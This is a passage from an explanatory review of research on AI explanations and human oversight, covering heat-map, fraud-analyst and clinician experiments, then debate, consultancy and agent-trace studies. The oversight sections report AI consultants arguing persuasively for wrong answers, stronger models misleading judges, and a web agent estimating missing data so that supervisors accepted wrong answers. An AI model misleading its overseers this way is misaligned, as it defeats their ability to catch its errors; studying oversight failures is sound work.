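| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because people at 70% were already close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

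The averages describe few of the participants well. With fully correct maps, 23 of 51 people scored at least 80%, while many others scored near 50%. If the other 28 were all guessing, the 23 averaged about 92%. When the maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Incorrect maps therefore mostly reduced the number of people who succeeded, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

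The likely reason is that the task depends on a single rule. Participants who realise that a peak under the highlighted area means class A can answer most of the questions, while the rest have to guess. A heat map in the right place makes this rule fairly easy to discover during practice, but a shifted map also covers random movement, which hides the pattern. The practice results fit this account. The group with fully correct maps averaged reliably above chance by the seventh line, whereas the other groups never averaged clearly above chance during practice.

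Shifted maps probably also made the rule harder to apply, since even the four people who described it correctly with the 70% maps scored no more than 75%. Accuracy might decline more gradually with a model that relies on many small clues. Baer and colleagues had no group without heat maps, so they can't tell whether the 70% and 55% maps misled people or just didn't help them.

People who predicted well did not always describe the pattern correctly. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with fully correct maps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some may have learned to recognise the shape under the highlighted area but been unable to describe it. Others may have learned how to use the heat map without understanding what the AI was supposed to be doing. Two coders also had to classify the short written answers, and they initially disagreed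 on 27 of the 200.

The difference matters most to people such as auditors, who have to report what a model relies on. An auditor could pass a forward simulation test, in which people predict the model's outputs, and still be wrong about what the model relies on.

### Metrics for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation can also be a statement, such as "the model would have classified this mushroom as edible if it had had no smell." In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven automatic metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 such explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The metrics included the number of features changed, the size of the changes, and how closely the altered case resembled real ones.

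Participants rated whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. Across all 85 explanations, only one of the seven metrics correlated significantly with the combined rating (0.31). That metric measures how much closer the altered case is to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size.

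Some correlations were stronger within a single topic, but they differed between topics. Several metrics correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms, as strongly as −0.64, while the correlations for obesity were mostly positive and those for heart disease were weak. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. However, their rating scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and they don't mention reversing it, so the preferences may have been the other way round. Either way, a metric that correlated with better ratings on one topic could correlate with worse ratings on another.

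Combining metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with several kinds of statistical model. On average, every kind predicted the ratings of new explanations less accurately than guessing the average rating.

With 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more. More importantly, it measured ratings rather than performance. The pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues showed that the two can differ, so a metric that predicted ratings perfectly could still fail to identify the explanations that help users.

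### How a weak correlation can arise

These weak correlations don't necessarily mean that faithfulness is unimportant to users. One possible cause is noise in the human data, which reduces a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues had about two people judge each photograph with each explanation. Suppose that people's true accuracy averages 80% and varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 15 points. With two people per photograph, only about 25% of the variation in the measured scores would be real. A true correlation of 0.5 between the metric and people's accuracy would then appear as 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25, even if the metric had no noise. With 30 people per photograph, it would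 appear as 0.46.

Testing a narrow range of explanations can also hide a relationship. If Baer and colleagues had tested only 55% and 70% correctness, they would have concluded that correctness made no difference. Nguyen and colleagues calculated correlations for only two methods, both among the best available. Colin and colleagues compared six, but with six methods a correlation has to be above about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size could easily miss a moderate relationship.

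The metric may also measure something other than faithfulness. In the pointing game, a map scores well if it highlights the object, regardless of what the classifier uses. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map highlights the snow and scores badly, even though it is the map a developer needs. Similarly, a deletion score may partly reflect how unfamiliar the blanked-out images are to the classifier.

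Sometimes people don't need the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues found that people often judged a label correctly even when the explanation map missed the object, presumably because they could recognise the object themselves.

None of these explains everything. Baer and colleagues knew how correct their heat maps were, tested a wide range of correctness, and used a task that people could not do by recognising something familiar. Correctness mattered, but more than half of the people given fully correct maps still scored below 80%. The fox maps probably reflect a real gap between faithfulness and usefulness too, because they showed people where to look but not what to look for. A large loss of faithfulness can clearly make an explanation useless, but the smaller differences in faithfulness between popular methods don't reliably predict which one will help users.

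### The argument for benchmarks

One argument for benchmarks is that people can succeed with an explanation that isn't true, so user success alone cannot establish faithfulness. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues mostly argue for more evaluation with users, but they accept that faithfulness is usually necessary, citing Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020).

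On the dog photographs, for example, people with the map that ignored the classifier were 61.7% accurate, compared with 56.7% for people with extremal perturbation. Anyone choosing between the two by users' accuracy would have picked the map that contained no information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the map's success on wrong labels to its poor quality, which led people to reject more labels.

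The argument is weaker against forward simulation on new inputs. Colin and colleagues' placebo maps did not clearly help on any of their three tasks, because people can't learn what a classifier will do next from a picture unrelated to it. But even this test can't establish that someone has understood the model correctly, as shown by the nine people whose predictions were good but whose descriptions were wrong.

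A related argument, supported by good evidence, is that false explanations can persuade people. Extremal perturbation and the similar photographs led people to accept more wrong labels, and 37% of the people with 55% correct heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group was close to guessing. This is a strong argument against relying on ratings but a weaker one against user tests in general, because researchers found the problem by testing users on cases where the model or the explanation was wrong. A faithfulness benchmark would not have shown that people were accepting too many labels.

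Benchmarks are also the only practical option for research that doesn't have a user yet. Orgad and colleagues emphasise practical decisions, but they also cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. One of their own examples supports him. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that looks up stored associations. This suggested no immediate action, but it later helped other researchers develop methods for editing the facts stored in a model.

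Moshkovitz and colleagues also largely exempt such work. They mainly criticize methods that researchers present as useful to someone, which seems like the right distinction. The studies of attribution maps and counterfactuals aren't relevant to this argument, because those tools have always been meant for people to use.

### The argument for user tests

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have improved metrics without checking whether the improvements help anyone. They had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% of the papers as proposing new methods and 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, but only 11% as including a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

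In a survey of 34 people who had worked with explanation methods, only 35% had used quantitative metrics to evaluate explanations in a recent project, and 44% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small and probably overrepresents people who like these methods, but the results suggest that the available benchmarks don't measure what practitioners need to know.

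Orgad and colleagues ask for user studies only for some tools. For tools that change a model's behaviour, they want researchers to compare them with prompting and fine-tuning, as Wu and colleagues did in AxBench without human participants. They also want evidence that these tools leave the model's other abilities intact. For tools that help people make decisions, they want researchers to measure whether those decisions improve. They treat whether an explanation is faithful and whether people can understand it as separate questions, and the results with fully correct heat maps support this distinction.

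Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers choose a specific task, test whether an automatic metric predicts how well people do it, and only then use the metric in place of people. Results from Colin and colleagues support testing the metric separately for each task. Saliency was among the least useful methods in the husky and wolf task and among the most useful in the leaf task, so no single ranking of the methods could have been right for both.

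In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of the same paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes the field will eventually agree on a challenge that does for explainability what ImageNet did for computer vision. Some critics of current benchmarks would like better ones, so the two sides are closer than they may seem.

The similarity measure that Colin and colleagues used could be a candidate for such a metric. They tried it only after seeing that the maps had failed to help people on the fox task, and they tested it on just three tasks, so it needs to be tested again. Researchers could choose new pairs of categories, use the measure to predict where maps will help, and then test people. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. A metric that predicts how well online workers do might not predict how well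 botanists or radiographers do.

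## Experiments on decisions made with AI explanations

Decision experiments measure how well people decide whether to accept an AI system's answer, and whether an explanation helps them do it.

### Separating the explanation from the answer

In the standard design, people make decisions alone, with the AI's answer, or with the AI's answer and an explanation. The researchers know the correct decision in every case, so they can score all three conditions the same way.

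To measure whether an AI system's explanations improve people's decisions, researchers have to compare people who see both the system's answer and its explanation with people who see only the answer. A comparison with people working alone isn't enough, because when the system is more accurate than its users, they can improve by copying its answers, even if the explanations are meaningless.

Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. If the experiment had not tested the prediction without the heat map, the researchers would have seen only the total gain of 6 points and might have credited the heat map with much of it.

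Some researchers leave out the condition in which people see an AI system's predictions without explanations. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues had five anaesthetists use surgical records to judge whether a patient was at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with an AI system that explained its predictions than alone. But as Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, the experiment lacked this condition, so it provides no evidence that the explanations helped.

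The order of the conditions also matters. The neurosurgeons worked alone first and had the heat maps last, so practice could account for some of their improvement. Other small clinical studies use a similar sequence so that each participant supplies data for every condition. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) took ten sonographers through three stages of estimating the age of a fetus. The eye disease study in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* had six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper. These three probably understood the explanations better than an ordinary user would.

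Randomly assigning participants to separate groups avoids practice effects but requires more people. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of written cases with images. Some saw only a diagnosis from GPT-4, others saw its five most likely diagnoses in order, and others saw a diagnosis with the reasoning behind it. Because one group saw a diagnosis without an explanation, the design can isolate the effect of the reasoning. The researchers call the study a proof of concept because it used written cases rather than patients.

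### How accuracy can hide overreliance

Even with the right comparison, an overall accuracy score can miss most of what an explanation does. Suppose a user makes 100 decisions, each with two options, and the AI is right in 80 of them. We record which of its answers the user accepts:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
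| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 82 |

With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. The user therefore scores 72 + 12 = 84 without explanations and 76 + 6 = 82 with them. The score falls by only two points, but the share of the AI's errors that the user catches falls from 60% (12 of 20) to 30% (6 of 20).

The explanations made this user more willing to accept answers in general, from 80 out of 100 to 90. The user makes four more correct decisions when the AI is right and six fewer when it is wrong. If accepting a wrong answer means a missed tumour and rejecting a right one means a second scan, the overall effect is much worse than the accuracy scores suggest.

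The scores also depend on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of its answers that are right, and suppose the user goes on accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The explanations raise acceptance of right answers from 90% to 95% and of wrong answers from 40% to 70%, so accuracy changes by

0.05 × p − 0.30 × (1 − p)

The explanations have no net effect on accuracy when the AI is right about 86% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they raise accuracy from 88.5% to about 91.8%. With an AI that is right half the time, they lower it from 75% to 62.5%. Researchers who choose the cases for an experiment can therefore make the same explanations look helpful or harmful without meaning to. Something like this happened when Nguyen and colleagues tested explanations on photographs of dogs.

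For this reason, researchers should report decisions on right and wrong AI answers separately. They should also use a realistic proportion of each, or at least adjust their results to reflect one.

### Fraud analysts and a balanced set of transactions

Such choices can affect a study's conclusions. Two experiments on credit-card fraud involved the same three professional fraud analysts, online retailer and explanation methods, but their conclusions differed.

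The retailer used an AI model to score every order's risk of fraud from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved orders below 500 and rejected those above 617. Analysts reviewed the uncertain orders in between, looking at details such as the addresses, the items and the card's history.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the earlier experiment, which used past orders already known to be fraudulent or legitimate. The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six characteristics that had contributed most to the score, in red if they suggested fraud and green if they suggested a legitimate order. It came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models made of decision trees.

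The analysts reviewed 200 orders in each of the first two stages and 300 with each kind of explanation. Half of the orders were fraudulent, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the analysts had | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
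| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but brought their accuracy down to the level of guessing. With explanations, they recovered some of the lost accuracy. That sounds like modest support for explanations, but none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. (Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as significant, which is not what Jesus and colleagues reported.)

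The analysts rated TreeInterpreter the most favourably of the three methods, but they were least accurate when using it. The differences in accuracy were too small to be conclusive.

The most serious weakness was the balanced sample. Half of its orders were fraudulent, compared with only about 15% of the orders that the retailer's analysts normally review. People who are used to the lower rate will approve most orders, and the analysts approved about 77% of the sample when they had the score. With so many fraudulent orders in the sample, this habit guarantees a lot of mistakes.

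### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the real fraud rate of 15%. They gave the analysts new orders to review and let them refer doubtful ones to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They also increased the sample to 500 orders per condition and added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing characteristics picked at random from those the model used and the other listing irrelevant characteristics, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

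The other major change was in how Amarasinghe and colleagues scored the analysts' decisions. Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, but some cost a retailer more than others. The researchers therefore estimated the share of possible revenue that would be lost to the analysts' mistakes.

By their estimates, a legitimate $100 order is worth $400, because the customer will probably spend another $300 later. Blocking it costs $80 on average, from a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 in future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which includes the lost goods, bank charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

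Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. The 85 legitimate orders are worth $34,000. Each missed fraud costs $300 and each blocked legitimate order costs $80. If she misses eight frauds and blocks ten legitimate orders, her accuracy is 82% and her mistakes cost $3,200, or 9.4% of the possible revenue. Blocking five fewer legitimate orders or catching five more frauds would raise her accuracy to 87%, but the first would reduce the loss to 8.2% and the second to 5.0%.

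These were the results:

| What the analysts had | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With random characteristics | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
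| With irrelevant characteristics | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

This time, the score alone made the analysts significantly more accurate as well as faster. They referred 2.2% of orders to a senior colleague instead of 5.9%. Since the researchers added ten minutes for every referral, the drop in referrals accounts for roughly 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. Revenue loss hardly changed, because the analysts caught no more frauds than before and had mainly stopped blocking so many legitimate orders.

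Explanations did not significantly improve anything compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by about 15 seconds per order. Real explanations also did no better than the placebos.

The analysts could tell the real explanations from the placebos, though. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with only the score, and of 27% to 36% with real explanations. With the placebos, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information on the screen as worse than when they had only the order details. Experts can evidently recognise a bad explanation and still make much the same decisions with it as with a good one.

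The researchers should have paid more attention to the share of frauds caught. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone, but between 30% and 41% in all five conditions with an explanation, real or fake. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the difference could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if showing any explanation made people more willing to approve orders.

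The order of the conditions could also be responsible, since the researchers again introduced the explanations last, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by then the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations, which would make the placebos look like less of a hindrance than they were.

### Why the two fraud experiments disagreed

In the 2021 experiment, the score seemed to reduce the analysts' accuracy, and explanations seemed to restore some of it. In the experiment a year later, the score did not reduce accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues mainly attribute the difference to the fraud rate. The fraud rate affects what analysts expect. It also affects what an accuracy figure means, because approving every order would be 50% accurate in the earlier experiment and 85% accurate in the later one.

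They changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Chance may also have affected the results, because the earlier experiment had only 200 orders for each of its baselines. If the 51% for the score alone was low by chance, the explanations would have looked better than they were.

Neither experiment can show how fraud analysts in general would respond. Only three people took part, who were all the analysts available for this work. They also had little time to get used to each kind of explanation and didn't get the feedback on their mistakes that they normally would at work. With feedback, they might have learned when an explanation was worth reading.

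Interviews afterwards suggested that the three used the explanations differently. One used them to find parts of the order that needed another look, and took them seriously only if they matched personal experience. Another stopped using explanations that did not make sense, and was faster as a result. The third carefully double-checked them, which a busy analyst might not do with live orders.

The results do not rule out that other kinds of explanation would help. The analysts saw only orders the model was unsure about, and a list of reasons for an uncertain score may not give them much to act on. Explanations might help them spot errors in confident scores, but the retailer's system never shows them most of those orders.

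### Clinicians and faulty explanations

Clinical results are more mixed than those on fraud, and many of the clinical studies are weak. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 medical-imaging studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias. The study with the neurosurgeons was one of the eight.

Some experiments do favour explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. The clinicians were better at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones when they had explanations. Because this experiment directly tests appropriate reliance by comparing decisions made with and without explanations, it is stronger evidence than a study in which clinicians said they liked a heat map.

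This study was one of 11 that the review grouped together because clinicians' trust had matched the AI's competence. Three of the 11 still reported problems such as overreliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

Researchers can also test whether doctors read explanations critically by giving them false ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, doctors chose insulin doses first alone, then with an AI's suggested dose, and finally with both the dose and an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation so that it gave the wrong weights to the patient's characteristics, without warning the doctors. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations described a rare but plausible case.

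A shuffled explanation is a harsher test than a placebo because it makes false claims. If doctors are as willing to follow the suggested dose with a false explanation as with a true one, the explanation's content is not informing their decisions. Showing that true explanations help still requires comparing decisions made with them to decisions made with the suggested dose alone.

### Reviews that combine many experiments

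*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as the fraud analysts did.

Experiments use different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 74% of people without it.

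But people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that cared only about the measured performance would, on average, have done better to use the stronger one alone.

Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into questions such as which parts of a task to give the AI.

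That goes further than Vaccaro and colleagues' data can support. They mostly compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. If explanations helped in some settings and did harm in others, the effects could cancel out. They acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect whether the effect of explanations depends on, for example, the type of AI. Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy, which can stay almost the same even when people catch half as many errors.

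Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), had results more favourable to explanations. AI agents found and analysed 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

However, this again measures the answer and the explanation together. An AI that gives explanations may also give better answers, or researchers may test it on tasks where AI is more useful. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

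*How explainable AI affects human performance* reports that an older review by Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with AI answers and explanations than alone, but no better than with the answers and no explanations. We would expect this if the benefit came from the answers rather than the explanations.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* covers only one kind of explanation, saliency maps. In its 68 user studies, the maps sometimes improved performance, but they often had no effect or made it worse. The method used to produce the map mattered surprisingly little. This fits the weak relationship between automatic scores and usefulness, since most of those scores are meant for choosing between methods.

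The task mattered more. Maps helped more often when people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its output or finding a bias, than when they had to judge the image, as a radiographer does. The benefit usually appeared only where the AI's prediction was wrong when people judged the AI, and only where it was right when they judged the image.

The result for judging images raises doubts about using saliency maps as a safeguard. If a map helps only when the AI is right, it may do little more than persuade people to accept the AI's answer. As in the worked example, people would then accept more right answers without getting better at catching errors. The review did not exclude studies for poor methods or require a comparison with unexplained AI, so its pattern of results is a rough guide at best.

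### When checking an explanation is easier than redoing the task

Explanations seem to help when they let people verify the answer, as Fok and Weld argued in a 2023 review. A user who receives an answer can accept it, redo the task, or check the explanation. An explanation is useful if checking it takes much less effort than redoing the task and usually reveals when the answer is wrong.

Suppose an AI reads a 40-page lease and reports that the tenant must give 60 days' notice. Reading the whole lease to check this would take the user 40 minutes. If the explanation quotes clause 14, the user can read that clause in a minute and will see the mistake if the clause says 90 days.

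A heat map on an X-ray offers no such shortcut. It may save the radiographer some searching, but she still has to decide whether the highlighted bone is broken. Similarly, the fraud explanations could show an analyst that the delivery address had raised the score, but the analyst still had to work out whether the customer was a thief or was buying someone a present. When the researchers asked what would improve the explanations, a common answer was that they should be easy to check against the rest of the order or the team's usual practice.

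In their AIhub article on the usefulness of explanations, Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment that supports this idea. Participants had to find the article that matched a summary, a task that stood in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made them more confident but significantly worse at choosing. In one case, the methods did not highlight the phrase about rising river levels that distinguished the right article from the others.

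The researchers then designed highlights for this particular task, marking the passages of each article that most resembled the summary. Participants did better with these than with the model's score alone or with the standard explanations. The new highlights do not explain the model at all. They put the evidence for the decision where people can compare it, which may be all that many users want from an explanation. (The participants were not experts, and the researchers have yet to test the highlights on real assignments.)

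An explanation of how the model reached its answer can also expose a mistake if the reasons are visibly bad. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that this happened when members of the public interpreted radiology reports. In some cases, participants switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation, even though their first judgment and the AI's prediction were both wrong.

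To use an explanation in this way, people need enough knowledge to recognise a bad reason. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI outperformed either alone when the people were the stronger partner, but not when the AI was. In one study they discuss, an AI was 73% accurate at classifying both birds and fake hotel reviews. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations will be least useful as a check where people rely most on the AI's superior skill.

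Even an explanation that is easy to check can mislead by leaving something out. If clause 22 of the lease shortens the notice period for some tenants, a user who reads only clause 14 will approve a wrong answer and have good reason to feel confident in it. This risk grows as explanations leave out more, and a person supervising an AI agent often has to rely on a summary of many steps.

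## Experiments on people overseeing AI answers and AI agents

People overseeing an AI often have no quick way to check its work. They may have to judge an answer in a field they know little about, or approve the work of an agent that took forty steps while they were doing something else. Oversight experiments put people in these situations and record how many of the AI's mistakes they catch.

### Questions that only the researchers can answer

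For such an experiment, researchers need questions that participants can't answer alone but whose answers the researchers can check. One method is to hide information from the participants. For example, a participant might judge which of two answers correctly explains why a character in a long story leaves her village. Two AI models have the story, but the judge sees only what they write about it. The researchers also have the story, so they know the right answer. The judge has to depend on the models, much as a supervisor would depend on a system that knows more than the supervisor does.

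Other researchers recruit people with no expertise in the subject and hide nothing from them. To test oversight of programs or agents, they plant an error or choose outputs they have already checked.

The judge may get a written critique of a single answer, or a debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

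### Debates on unfamiliar subjects

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, with 507 human participants divided among five conditions. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only concerned exploratory research.

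Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed, and the rest with a true one, so the researchers could count both the people a debate corrected and the people it misled.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

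Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable route to human oversight, but the evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Final accuracy, which matters most to a supervisor, differed by nine points. With roughly 100 people per condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

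Pooling judgments seemed to help. With people's answers combined in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate.

People were correct more often when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An organisation could therefore accept the confident judgments and send the rest to an expert, although only 28% of judgments were that confident.

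AI models also served as judges. Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. AI judges would therefore have been a poor guide to how people respond to debates.

### When the judge knows which answer the AI prefers

Unlike a consultant that is wrong half of the time, a real AI assistant is usually right, and its supervisors know this. They also usually see the answer it actually gives. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people under these conditions in *Confirmation bias*.

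In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own answer, chatted with GPT-3.5, which was already an old model, and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

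Participants were 55% accurate alone and 71% accurate after the chat. The model alone was 75% accurate, so participants would have done better by copying its direct answers.

Half of the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. But people who had read them moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong. Catching such errors is the main purpose of oversight, but this last comparison was exploratory and needs replication.

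Participants chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer had been wrong. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out how. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it, so the participant only had to agree. In another 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. If only these 40 are counted, people overcame the model's error in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

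In a second study, participants used online research to check long answers from GPT-4, and some of them also received research guidance written by GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

### Earlier experiments with hidden texts and planted bugs

Some earlier results were more encouraging. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% with consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60% for people who had only the question and the possible answers. Khan and colleagues also found, as Recchia and colleagues point out, that stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

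The hidden text probably explains much of the difference from the results on supersonic flight. Debaters who have a story can quote it, and the judge can use a genuine quotation as evidence without trusting either debater. Without a shared text, the judge has to decide which debater sounds more believable. Carro and colleagues note that debate has not consistently beaten direct answering in experiments where the debaters had no extra information, though the judges in those experiments were AI models.

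People's knowledge of the subject also matters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19, a subject many people already had firm opinions about, and were 70.1% accurate after a debate.

OpenAI's 2024 critique study tested written criticism of computer programs. People inserted bugs into the programs, so the researchers knew which bugs reviewers should find. An AI critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. This suggests that people can usefully filter an AI's criticism when they can look at the line of code it refers to.

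### Three studies of agent traces

An agent's trace should offer the same opportunity, because each claim in it refers to an action that the supervisor can look up. But a trace contains so many claims that checking them is difficult. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of this problem with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

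In the first study, participants supervised Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent, on three tasks at once. Participants and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts and a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten. The hardest task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and ten of twelve attempts were wrong.

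The most common fault was that the agent could not find the children's price and estimated it. This happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The researchers marked leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. But every participant had the trace, so the study shows how often they missed errors with it, not whether it helped them.

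In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answer to a finished task was correct. They could still open the full trace, and they also had one of three summaries. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. The second, a citation summary, was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying a museum membership did not want guest passes.

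| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan but hides how badly the agent carried out a step. But each summary was tested on its own three tasks, so the tasks used with the specification may have been easier.

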